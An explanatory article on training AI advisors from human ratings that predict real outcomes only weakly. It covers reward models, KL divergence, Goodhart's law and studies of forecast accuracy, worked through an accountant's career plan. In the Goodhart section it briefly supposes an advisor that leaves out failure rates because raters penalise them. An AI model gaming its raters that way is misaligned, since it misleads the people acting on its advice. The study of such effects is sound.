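# Optimizing AI advisors against human ratings that only weakly predict outcomes

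## How an AI advisor is trained on human ratings

An AI advisor is a language model that recommends what a person or organization should do. Developers train such models largely on ratings. People, or models standing in for them, judge which answers are better, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Raters can judge a recipe or a summary fairly well on the spot, but career or investment advice is harder because they have to score it years before anyone can see how it turned out. Studies often find that judgments made in advance predict later results only weakly, which raises the question of how optimizing an advisor hard for such judgments affects its advice.

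An accountant aged 35 with $60,000 in savings asks an AI advisor whether to leave her firm and open her own practice, and what to do with the money in the meantime. The advisor writes a ten-year plan in which she stays two more years, builds a list of clients, keeps her savings in index funds, and then leaves. A rater reads the plan today and gives it a rating, U, of 6 out of 7. The outcome, V, is how well things turn out for her if she follows the plan, judged at the end of the ten years. The ten years are the horizon.

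Requests like hers are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines a random sample of 1 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. About 6% of users wanted guidance on what to do in their own lives, and 26% of those conversations concerned careers and 11% personal finance. People also seem to act on the advice. In an experiment in *Tailored to you* (2026), people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

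### From comparisons to a trained advisor

The standard method goes back to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, was fine-tuned on answers written by contractors. An advisor at this stage produces passable plans in the right format. This advisor, not yet optimized for ratings, is called the base policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. If the base policy is asked the accountant's question a hundred times, it will write a hundred somewhat different plans.

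Next, raters compare answers. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing answers is usually much easier than writing an ideal one from scratch. In the accountant's case, the rater might see the cautious plan next to a plan to resign now, borrow and hire two people. The rater would then mark the one that looks better.

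Developers then train a reward model, a second model that reads a request and an answer and returns a number. Training adjusts it until the numbers fit the raters' choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The reward model gives each plan a score, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. If the cautious plan scores one point more than the bold one, the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer it. With a two-point lead, the chance is 88%. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained were decent substitutes for a rater. They predicted the choices of labelers whose ratings were not used in training 69.6% of the time, while labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

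Developers use the reward model's score in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the advisor writes a plan, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the advisor's parameters to make high-scoring plans more likely. This process repeats across many thousands of requests. Best-of-n leaves the advisor's parameters unchanged. The system draws n plans from the base policy and gives the accountant the one with the highest score. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the advisor on the preferred and rejected answers.

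Companies usually repeat this procedure, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes developers continually updating the comparisons and the reward models. The raters can be users or AI models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one of several reward signals. To improve Claude's relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude write two answers to each invented scenario and had a separate copy of the model grade them against the company's written principles.

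The reward model's score can differ from the outcome because the reward model mispredicts the rater's judgment or because the rater mispredicts what will happen to the accountant. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the first kind of error, using a large reward model in place of the human rater. They listed as a limitation that their experiments did not capture the mismatch between raters' labels and what people actually want. Collecting more comparisons reduces the first kind of error and averages out individual raters' quirks, but it does not remove errors that raters share.

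### Why developers seldom train on outcomes

Developers could instead reward the advisor for good outcomes. They do something close to this in some fields, such as programming, where they can run tests on a program and see within seconds whether it passes. No such test exists for the accountant's plan.

The most obvious obstacle to training on real outcomes is delay. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Collecting a comparable set of ten-year outcomes would take ten years, and by then nobody would be using the model that gave the answers. It would also be expensive to follow thousands of people through their careers, and some of them would have to live with the consequences of bad plans. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate outcomes instead, citing the material and ethical difficulty of exposing real people to real consequences.

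The third obstacle is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the advice, even if outcomes could be measured quickly and cheaply. Suppose the accountant opens her practice and by 2036 earns twice her old salary. Perhaps she would have done as well by staying in her job, or by ignoring the advisor and asking her sister. Anthropic concedes that chat transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or how people acted afterwards. A company could estimate the average effect of its advice by randomly assigning people to different advisors, but that would compare the advisors and reveal very little about any single plan.

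So raters predict the outcome instead. A score given before the outcome is known is called a foresight rating. As far as Liang and colleagues know, companies that train consultancy chatbots on user feedback collect it immediately, before the user finds out whether the decision was right. Some safety researchers also prefer approval in advance on principle, because an AI rewarded for results might achieve them by means that no overseer would accept. But such predictions can be too hard for raters to make usefully. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labelers whether an answer was potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer.

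### What a correlation of 0.2 means

The outcome correlation, r, measures how closely ratings and outcomes are related over some set of advice. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. If r is 0.2 for career plans, ratings account for 4% of the variance in outcomes (0.2² = 0.04). Forecasting each plan's outcome from its rating would give errors only about 2% smaller than forecasting the average outcome every time. If ratings and outcomes both follow bell curves, the higher-rated of two randomly chosen plans turns out better about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

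Some of the other 96% is rater error, such as a weakness for confident prose, and much of it may be luck, such as a recession, an illness, or a large client moving away. A low r is therefore weak evidence that the raters are bad, since even a perfect judge of plans would have a low r in a field where outcomes depend mostly on chance. The distinction between error and luck matters once optimization starts, because an advisor can learn to write confident prose but can't write a plan that makes next year's recession less likely.

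The value of r also depends on the set of plans used to measure it. Here, the base policy writes those plans, and optimization changes which plans the policy writes.

### Measuring optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how far training or selection moves the advisor from its base policy in pursuit of higher ratings. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely each plan is under the optimized advisor and under the base policy. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, taken over the plans the optimized advisor writes. It is zero when the two behave identically. If 1% of the base policy's plans are of a certain kind, and the optimized advisor writes only plans of that kind in the same relative proportions, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6.

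For best-of-n there is a formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives the following values.

| Plans drawn (n) | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

The advisor's distance from the base policy grows slowly with n, the number of plans it picks from, so picking the best of 60,000 plans takes it less than three times as far as picking the best of 100. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base policy, to keep the advisor from drifting too far. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treat the limit on KL divergence as a budget, which they call the consensus recipe against over-optimization.

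Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain in score, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. An advisor that began every plan with the same odd greeting would be far from its base policy without being any better or worse, while a smaller, well-chosen change can matter more.

### Goodhart's law, in four versions

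The worry about optimizing for ratings is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that break down once policymakers rely on them. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, each of which could affect the accountant's plan.

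- Regressional Goodhart: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects its error, so the real gain is smaller than the measured gain. The top-rated plan out of a hundred is probably a good one, but it probably also reached a rater who happened to be in a generous mood.
- Extremal Goodhart: optimization reaches unusual cases in which the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Among ordinary plans the more detailed ones may work out better, while a plan that fixes every month until 2036 wins the highest score and leaves her no room to adapt.
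- Causal Goodhart: the measure and the goal go together without one producing the other, so pushing up the measure does nothing for the goal. Well-researched plans tend to quote salary figures, and adding salary figures to a careless plan raises its rating and leaves her prospects where they were.
- Adversarial Goodhart: an optimizing agent raises the measure by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The advisor leaves out how often new practices fail, because raters have given lower scores to plans that mention it.

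The four kinds of Goodhart effect often occur together. Gao and colleagues expected the causal kind to look much like the regressional kind in their experiments, and they thought their 2022 models were too weak to show the adversarial kind. That judgment is little evidence about the advisors of 2026.

### The argument and its missing step

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case against training advisors on ratings is short:

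1. Over the base policy's advice, ratings predict outcomes only weakly.
2. Developers optimize the advisor strongly for ratings.
3. Therefore the advisor's advice will be highly rated and poor.

"Poor" advice can mean advice that is worse than its ratings suggest, which is almost true by definition where rater error inflates the top scores. The stronger claim is that the optimized advice is worse than what the base policy would have given, so the accountant would have done better with an average plan from the unoptimized advisor. Aouad and colleagues similarly define overoptimization as a regime in which increasing the measured reward lowers the true reward.

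Optimizing against ratings that only weakly predict outcomes does not necessarily make plans worse. Suppose a rating is a plan's true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that expected quality then always rises with the rating, so more optimization never lowers it. At a correlation of 0.2, expected quality rises by only 0.04 points for every point of rating.

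In a different set-up, optimization can do real harm. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines when maximizing a simplified measure makes things worse, using an example with two goods, happiness and beauty. Suppose the goods are instead income and free time, the accountant's outcome is their sum, and raters notice only income. Limited hours force a trade-off between the two goods (in Neth's version, 2^income + 2^free time can be at most 20). A plan that maximizes income then gives her 4.25 units of income and no free time. This lowers her total if the base policy's plan would have given her 3 of each, for a total of 6, but raises it if that plan would have given her 2 of each, for a total of 4. Neth also constructs a case in which maximizing the measure maximizes the true goal as well.

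The step from "weakly related" to "harmful when optimized" therefore needs proof. If ratings and outcomes have a correlation of 0.2 over the base policy's ordinary plans, optimization could produce a small gain or a large loss. The same is true at a correlation of 0.9 if the few highest-scoring plans happen to be bad. Whether the accountant gains or loses depends on what kinds of errors the raters make, how far optimization moves the advisor from its base policy, and whether the advisor can cause those errors on purpose.

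## How well ratings made in advance predict outcomes

To measure r for plans like the accountant's, researchers would need a few hundred plans, a rating for each, and ten years to see how the people who followed them fared. Nobody seems to have run such a study. Existing research instead covers how well experts pick research ideas, how people judge advice they have just received, and how well forecasters predict experiments and world events. Most of the correlations lie between about −0.1 and 0.8, though a couple from very small samples are well below zero. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the studies counted as a judgment and as an outcome.

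### Research ideas before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, came closest to testing rated plans. They started from their earlier experiment, in which experts in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text) and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote research ideas. Reviewers scored each idea from 1 to 10 without knowing its source, and on average they preferred the AI's ideas.

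For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea, assigned at random within topics they had chosen. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the choice of dataset but had to keep the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the finished projects, with four or five reviewers per project, again without knowing whether a human or an AI had thought of the idea.

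The overall score of the AI ideas fell 1.98 points, from 5.38 to 3.41. The score of the human ideas fell 0.63 points, from 4.60 to 3.97, so the AI ideas lost their lead and ended up behind. With each idea counted once, their final deficit could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the two losses is very unlikely to be (p = 0.004).

A fall in the average doesn't show whether r is high or low. If every idea had lost exactly two points, the early ratings would have predicted the later ones perfectly. The value of r depends on whether the ideas that scored higher before the work also scored higher after it, and mostly they didn't. Overall scores correlated at −0.09 among the 24 AI ideas and at 0.16 among the 19 human ones. Early ratings on narrower criteria were no better at predicting later ones.

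| Criterion | r, AI ideas | r, human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

These samples are tiny. The usual 95% confidence interval for the overall correlation runs from about −0.48 to 0.32 for AI ideas and from about −0.32 to 0.57 for human ideas. The results are consistent with ratings that have no predictive value and with ratings that have a respectable r of 0.3. The interval for the −0.32 correlation for excitement also includes zero, and one correlation of that size among eight is not very surprising. The study is good evidence that r was not high, but it can't reliably distinguish an r of 0 from an r of 0.2.

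The comparison between AI and human ideas is more troubling than either correlation. Reviewers gave higher scores to the source whose scores later fell more, so anyone who used the ratings to choose between the sources would have gained nothing and may have done worse. Correlations calculated within each group don't measure this difference between the groups.

Si and colleagues also looked at why the scores fell. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that an idea's method would succeed when they scored it. One reviewer wrote of an AI idea, "This is pretty hard to predict," and added that everything depended on how the experiments turned out. Afterwards, almost every reviewer considered the results, and many noticed missing comparisons or high computing costs that nobody had raised before.

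Some ideas also earned points for planned work that was never done. One AI idea proposed recruiting native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers, which was a major reason for its high excitement scores. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticized the paper for lacking human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way. Excluding those six did not change the main findings, so this explains only a small part of the fall in scores. The same could happen to the accountant's plan, which might get a 6 because it includes a monthly review with a mentor, even if she never holds one.

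The outcome in this study was also a reviewer's score. Reviewers of a finished paper can judge the work much better than reviewers of a proposal because they can see whether the method worked, but they still can't tell whether the paper will matter in five years. The two groups of reviewers came from a similar population, so any tastes they shared would have raised the correlation between their scores, while disagreements among reviewers would have lowered it.

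### Advice that people valued or followed

Companies collect large numbers of ratings from people about the advice they receive. *Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) tested how well recipients judge advice when its results can be counted. Across a series of studies, 8,693 adults played a game after reading advice from earlier players. In the first study, which Young (2022) describes for the British Psychological Society, more than 1,000 people had 60 seconds to find as many words as they could in a grid of 16 letters.

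Advice from the best players helped no more than advice from other players. Participants still believed it had helped more, even though nobody had told them how well their advisors had played. The best players had given more advice, and recipients apparently took the larger amount as a sign that the advice was better.

This is a systematic rater error, one caused by a feature of the advice. Unlike errors caused by a rater's passing mood, it is likely to push every rater's judgment in the same direction, and an advisor can produce more of the feature at will. The error persisted even though the game gave feedback after a minute. A player sees her own score but not the score she would have had with different advice, which is a small version of the difficulty in the accountant example. The finding is about average belief and average benefit, so it doesn't give a value of r.

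In a trial much closer to real use, the UK government's AI Security Institute recruited a representative British sample of 2,302 people (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Everyone filled in questionnaires on mood and well-being before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later.

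At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, where the chatbot had also given suggestions. Stakes made little difference, and people followed advice that an AI grader classed as high-stakes more than 60% of the time. Yet the well-being of those who had discussed a problem was slightly lower than the control group's right after the conversation and nearly the same by the follow-up. People who followed the advice did report larger gains than people who didn't, but so did those who followed tips about their hobbies, perhaps only because people who are ready to change something both act on suggestions and feel better.

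Luettgau and colleagues asked participants to rate advice immediately, for instance on how concrete, safe, valuable and surprising it was, and then related these ratings to whether people followed it. A stated intention to follow the advice predicted following it. Surprise did too, but more weakly, and the rating of the advice's value did not reliably predict it. The main results do not relate a participant's first-day ratings to her own later change in well-being.

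Ratings could still predict outcomes even though the trial found no average benefit. Advice could help half the participants and harm the other half, leaving the average unchanged, and ratings could predict who was helped and who was harmed. Three weeks is also too short to judge most career advice. If the accountant had taken part, she would have been asked how she felt long before she could have left her firm. The trial does show that people act on an AI's advice without good evidence that it helps them, so neither a high rating nor a decision to follow the advice is a reliable measure of the outcome.

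### Forecasts of experiments

Research on forecasting has found that advance judgments predict outcomes much better. For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), DellaVigna and Pope paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, under 18 different incentives. Some workers earned a cent for every 100 points, some earned money for charity, and some only learned how they compared with other workers. They showed 208 academic experts the results for three of the incentives and asked them to forecast the results for the other 15.

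The experts' average forecast correlated with the results at 0.77 across fifteen incentives. With so few incentives, the estimate is imprecise. Treating them as a random sample of possible incentives gives a 95% interval from about 0.43 to 0.92. Even the lower end is well above any correlation Si and colleagues found for overall scores.

The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of their individual forecasts. DellaVigna and Pope also compared the order of the forecasts with the order of the results, and found a rank correlation of about 0.4 for a typical individual and about 0.8 for the average of a group. Experts with more citations or a higher academic rank were not more accurate, and students and online workers ranked the incentives as well as the professors did.

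Averaging helps because it cancels errors that judges make independently. If each judge alone has a correlation of r₁ with the outcome, and any two judges' forecasts correlate with each other at c, then the average of k judges has a correlation of

rₖ = r₁ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c))

Going from 0.4 for one expert to 0.8 for 208 implies that c is about 0.25, so the experts disagreed a lot. With that c, five experts would reach about 0.63, and no number could exceed 0.8. If the experts had agreed closely, with c at 0.9, even an unlimited number would have reached only 0.42. The formula applies whether the experts are mostly right together or mostly wrong together, because it uses only how much they agree.

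The group figure is often more relevant for AI advisors, because a reward model learns from many raters' comparisons and so is closer to an average judge than to any single rater. But averaging does not reduce errors that raters share, such as a preference for longer advice.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed all 100 projects that researchers posted between 2020 and 2024 on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects forecasts of studies before their results are public. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results to check them against. Forecasters overestimated the effects, but their average forecast was "quite predictive" of the true effect. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and confident forecasters were less accurate than less confident ones. This suggests that giving extra weight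 to confident raters could make ratings worse.

*Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025), a meta-analysis of 104 papers, found moderate correlations for the different task of predicting whether a published finding would hold up when other researchers repeated the study. Average survey forecasts correlated with the results at 0.47, and prices in prediction markets, where forecasters bet against each other, correlated at 0.54.

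Evans and colleagues also tested a task similar to raters comparing two answers. They took pairs of policies that researchers had tried on the same outcome and checked whether forecasters had picked the better one. Only some ways of combining the forecasts beat random guessing.

In another experiment, a crowd of experts got the direction of an effect wrong. Researchers handed in "lost" wallets and counted how many came back. Economists predicted that 69% of wallets with no money would return, 69% of those with $13, and 66% of those with $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. Across these three conditions, the average forecast and the result correlate at about −0.76. Three data points prove little in general, but averaging the forecasts clearly didn't correct the economists' shared belief that money tempts people to steal.

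Forecasts of nudges, small changes in wording or presentation that aim to change behavior, look even worse. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) reanalyzed five studies with 640 forecasters. In one, practitioners predicted that the average nudge would get gym members to come 2.5 more times a week. The actual increase was about one visit every six weeks, so the forecasts were about 15 times too high. Forecasters predicted that text messages would raise flu vaccination by 4.5 percentage points, but the actual increase was 2.1. For 126 trials by American government nudge units, they predicted a gain of 5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 1.6. In all three cases, predicting no effect would have produced a smaller squared error than the behavioral scientists' forecasts.

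Bowen's findings are compatible with those of the DellaVigna studies because Bowen measured squared error and the DellaVigna studies measured r. Squared error increases when forecasts are too high overall, but r doesn't depend on their overall level. A practitioner who overestimates every nudge by exactly two visits a week has a large squared error and a perfect r. The ranking matters for choosing among plans, because inflating every rating equally does not change which plan comes first. Bowen doesn't report r, so the forecasts could have ranked the nudges well, badly or at random.

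Exaggerated expectations affect choices when people overestimate one kind of advice more than another. Bowen cites an experiment in which policymakers supported a carbon tax less when a nudge was also available, and supported it more again after learning how little the nudge would achieve. Similarly, a rater who overestimates small, clever tricks will prefer a plan full of them to one that requires the accountant to do tedious work for two years.

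Bowen also reanalyzed the key-pressing experiment. A straight line through the three results that the economists had already seen, which assumes that workers care only about pay, predicted the other results about as well as the economists did. So some of the 0.77 may reflect that people work harder for more money, which takes little expertise to foresee. In another project, DellaVigna and Pope asked experts how well experimental results would hold up if the task, the culture or the participants changed. According to a conference summary by Otis, the correlation between predicted and observed stability was weak.

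These forecasts differ from ratings of advice in two further ways. DellaVigna and Pope's experts knew that somebody would check their answers, and they could win up to $1,000 depending on accuracy, whereas nobody checks a rater's verdict on a ten-year plan. The result of each incentive was also an average over about 550 workers, which removed most of the luck, while the accountant's result is a single outcome that luck still affects.

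That second difference can by itself turn a high correlation into a low one. Suppose the choice of plan accounts for 4% of the variance in how people fare, and circumstances account for the rest. If a judge knew the average effect of every plan exactly, their ratings would correlate with individual outcomes at r = 0.2. If another judge's ratings correlated with the average effects at 0.77, as the experts' forecasts did, their correlation with individual outcomes would be 0.77 × 0.2, or about 0.15. So a rater who was rather good at recognizing good advice could have almost the same correlation that Si and colleagues found for human ideas.

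### Forecasts over years and decades

The outcomes discussed so far all arrived within months. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* reports on a tournament in which 86 teams of social scientists predicted social trends for each month of a year. On average, they were no more accurate than simple statistical models or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the topic they were predicting and based their predictions on past data.

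The best evidence for longer horizons comes from questions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock put to experts in 1988 and 1997 and could only score in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The experts estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 questions also covered changes to 40 national borders. Only 13 people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent only about an hour on the nuclear questions.

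Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't. Expertise helped on nuclear proliferation, where specialists averaged 0.034 across the three horizons and non-specialists 0.057, but not on borders, where specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092.

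The study's Brier scores can be roughly converted to correlations because it breaks each score into parts, including the variance of the outcomes and the amount of that variance the forecasts explained. For the nuclear specialists these were 0.078 and 0.046, so their forecasts explained about 59% of the variance. Their probabilities were also very well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, so r is close to the square root of 0.59, or 0.77. The same calculation gives about 0.55 for non-specialists on nuclear questions, and between 0.5 and 0.55 for both groups on borders.

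Those figures are high for horizons of up to 25 years, and there are reasons not to expect similar ones for career advice. The researchers chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a "sporting chance". All of the nuclear "yes" outcomes came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. A forecaster who correctly separated Pakistan from Sweden earned much of the available credit, and hardly any career plans are as easy to tell apart. Mixing the horizons also raises the figures slightly, because everyone knows that more will change in 25 years than in five.

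The forecasts are compatible with r falling as the horizon lengthens, but they don't demonstrate it. The average Brier score got worse by 0.002 for each additional year on nuclear questions and 0.005 on borders. But more events happen in a longer period, which makes the score worse even if forecasters sort countries just as well. Someone who answered "no change" to every nuclear question would have scored 0.02 at five years and 0.12 at 25. It is still reasonable to expect r to fall over longer horizons for personal advice, because recessions, illnesses and changes of heart have more time to affect the outcome.

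Older forecasts could in principle fill the gap without another 25-year wait. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, looked for such forecasts in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). He concluded that we can learn very little from past forecasting exercises of ten years or more, mostly because of how people wrote the forecasts down.

Many forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that might have settled it gave different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so readers can't tell how confident they were. There was usually no simple method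 to compare the forecasts with, so a high success rate could just mean that someone had predicted only easy things. Many exercises also had no plan for checking the answers, so forecasters had little reason to try hard.

These problems are worse for ratings of advice. Two raters who both give the accountant's plan a 6 out of 7 may expect quite different things, because the rating is neither a probability nor a forecast of her income or happiness in 2036. To calculate r, a researcher would have to decide ten years later what counted as a good outcome, and different reasonable choices would give different correlations.

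### How noise and narrow ranges lower r

Two statistical effects lower a measured r. Correcting for both makes raters look better, but whether that conclusion is right depends on what the corrected figure is used for.

The simpler effect is noise in the measurement of outcomes. Suppose a researcher calls the accountant and hundreds of others in 2036 and asks each how their career is going, from 1 to 7. Some will have had a bad morning. If only 36% of the variance in the answers reflects real differences between careers, the answers have a reliability of 0.36, and the measured correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of that number:

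measured r = true r × √reliability

A true correlation of 0.5 then shows up as 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. Dividing by 0.6 recovers the original.

Si and colleagues' outcomes have this kind of noise because each is an average of only four or five reviews, and reviewers disagree. If we assume those averages have a reliability of 0.6, correcting for the noise would raise the correlation for human ideas from 0.16 to 0.20. It would also widen the confidence interval to between about −0.41 and 0.74, since the correction adds no information to the sample. The correlation of −0.09 for AI ideas would become slightly more negative.

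Textbook versions of this correction also adjust for the unreliability of the ratings, to estimate how well they would predict outcomes if raters were perfectly consistent. But developers optimize an advisor against the actual ratings, inconsistencies included, so here only the outcome measure needs correcting. That correction shouldn't remove the effects of luck, because they are part of the outcome. If a recession ruins the accountant's practice, her outcome is bad, and a measure that records it as bad is accurate.

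A narrow range of advice lowers r in a different way. Imagine a collection of plans that includes some terrible ones, such as lending all $60,000 to a cousin with a restaurant idea. Raters mark those down, the people who follow them do badly, and over the whole collection r is 0.5. Now remove the terrible plans, leaving only sensible ones whose ratings vary half as much. If the relation between ratings and outcomes is a straight line with the same scatter throughout, r among the sensible plans is

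0.5 × 0.5 / √(1 − 0.5² + 0.5² × 0.5²) ≈ 0.28

The raters are exactly as good as before. They have simply lost the easy cases.

This probably affected the research ideas too. They all proposed new ways to prompt a language model, were meant to be feasible within three months, and were written by either an expert or a capable AI. The reviewers' r might well have been much higher if the collection had included ideas from random members of the public. Tetlock's list of countries shows the opposite effect, because it included both Sweden and North Korea.

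Whether to correct for a narrow range depends on which advice the advisor could give. A modern base policy rarely suggests plans as bad as lending everything to a cousin, so its plans cover a narrow range, and the lower, uncorrected correlation is the right one for choosing among them. A correlation from a broader set of plans would overstate how well the ratings predict outcomes within that range. The correction also assumes that the relationship stays linear outside the measured range, and strong optimization may push advice to where it doesn't.

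### The correlations compared

The highest correlations come from averaged forecasts of averaged results, or from forecasts of world events that differ greatly in likelihood. The low ones come from experts' ratings of similar ideas, each carried out by one person, which is the case most like the accountant's. None of the studies reports a correlation for personal advice over any time span. A correlation of 0.2 for an AI advisor's career plans is therefore a plausible but unmeasured assumption, and the true figure could be near zero or well above 0.2.

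In the table, a dash marks a missing r. "Rank" marks a rank correlation, and "converted" marks the rough conversions from Brier scores.

| Domain | Source | Horizon | Judge | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research ideas | Si and colleagues | Months | Average of reviewers | −0.09 |
| Human research ideas | Si and colleagues | Months | Average of reviewers | 0.16 |
| Tips for a word game | Levari and colleagues | Minutes | Individual recipients | — |
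| Personal advice from GPT-4o | Luettgau and colleagues | 2–3 weeks | Individual recipients | — |
| Incentives for key-pressing | DellaVigna and Pope | None (results existed but were secret) | Average of 208 experts | 0.77 |
| Incentives for key-pressing | DellaVigna and Pope | None (results existed but were secret) | Individuals | About 0.4 (rank) |
| 66 social science projects | DellaVigna and Vivalt | Varies | Average | — ("quite predictive") |
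| Replication of published findings | Evans and colleagues | Varies | Average of survey answers | 0.47 |
| Replication of published findings | Evans and colleagues | Varies | Prediction market | 0.54 |
| Effects of nudges | Bowen | Varies (four weeks for gym visits) | Individuals | — |
| Social trends | *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* | Up to 1 year | Teams | — |
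| New nuclear powers | Tetlock and colleagues | 5–25 years | Individual specialists | About 0.77 (converted) |
| New nuclear powers | Tetlock and colleagues | 5–25 years | Individual non-specialists | About 0.55 (converted) |
| Border changes | Tetlock and colleagues | 5–25 years | Individuals | 0.5–0.55 (converted) |
| Career or financial plans | None | 10 years | Any | — |

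## What selecting the best-rated advice gains and loses

Even if ratings of career plans correlate with outcomes at only 0.2, giving the accountant the top-rated plan helps her on average. The gain from best-of-n is easy to calculate if ratings and outcomes are jointly normal. Ratings then follow a bell curve, and so do the outcomes of plans that share a rating. The average outcome rises linearly with the rating, and the spread around it stays the same.

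The calculation covers only regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental Goodhart effect because it occurs with every inexact measure. They add that high-scoring options are still better on average than the rest.

### The selection formula

Put U and V in standard units, so that 0 is the average for the base policy's plans and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Any plan's outcome then has the form

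V = rU + √(1 − r²) × W

W stands for everything that affects the outcome and is unrelated to the rating. It also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two multipliers give V a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of r with U. Since W averages 0 at every rating, the expected outcome of a plan with rating U is

E[V given U] = rU

With r at 0.2, a plan rated two standard deviations above average should turn out 0.4 standard deviations better than average.

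Best-of-n picks the plan with the highest U and ignores W, so the winner's W is still 0 on average. The winner's expected outcome is therefore

E[V of the winner] = r × Mₙ

where Mₙ is the average of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. It has no simple exact formula, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, approximate it as (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. That comes within 0.01 of each exact value below.

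| Plans drawn (n) | Winner's average rating (Mₙ) | Expected outcome at r = 0.2 | Chance of a below-average outcome at r = 0.2 | Expected outcome at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 38% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 31% | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 25% | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.77 | 22% | 1.93 |

Suppose the system draws 1,000 plans for the accountant and r is 0.2. The top-rated plan's rating is 3.24 standard deviations above average, but its expected outcome is only 0.65 standard deviations above average. Outcomes still vary almost as much as they did before selection, with a standard deviation of 0.98 instead of 1. The top-rated plan therefore turns out worse than average about one time in four, compared with half the time for a plan picked at random.

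A perfect judge choosing among just three plans would expect an outcome of 0.85, so 1,000 plans with r at 0.2 are worth less than three plans with flawless ratings. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, prove an equivalent result in a simplified mathematical model of AI answers. Their reward model scores the relevant features of an answer correctly but also gives points for irrelevant ones. Best-of-n then achieves a fixed fraction of what a perfect reward model would achieve with the same answers:

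1 / √(1 + variance from irrelevant features / variance from relevant features)

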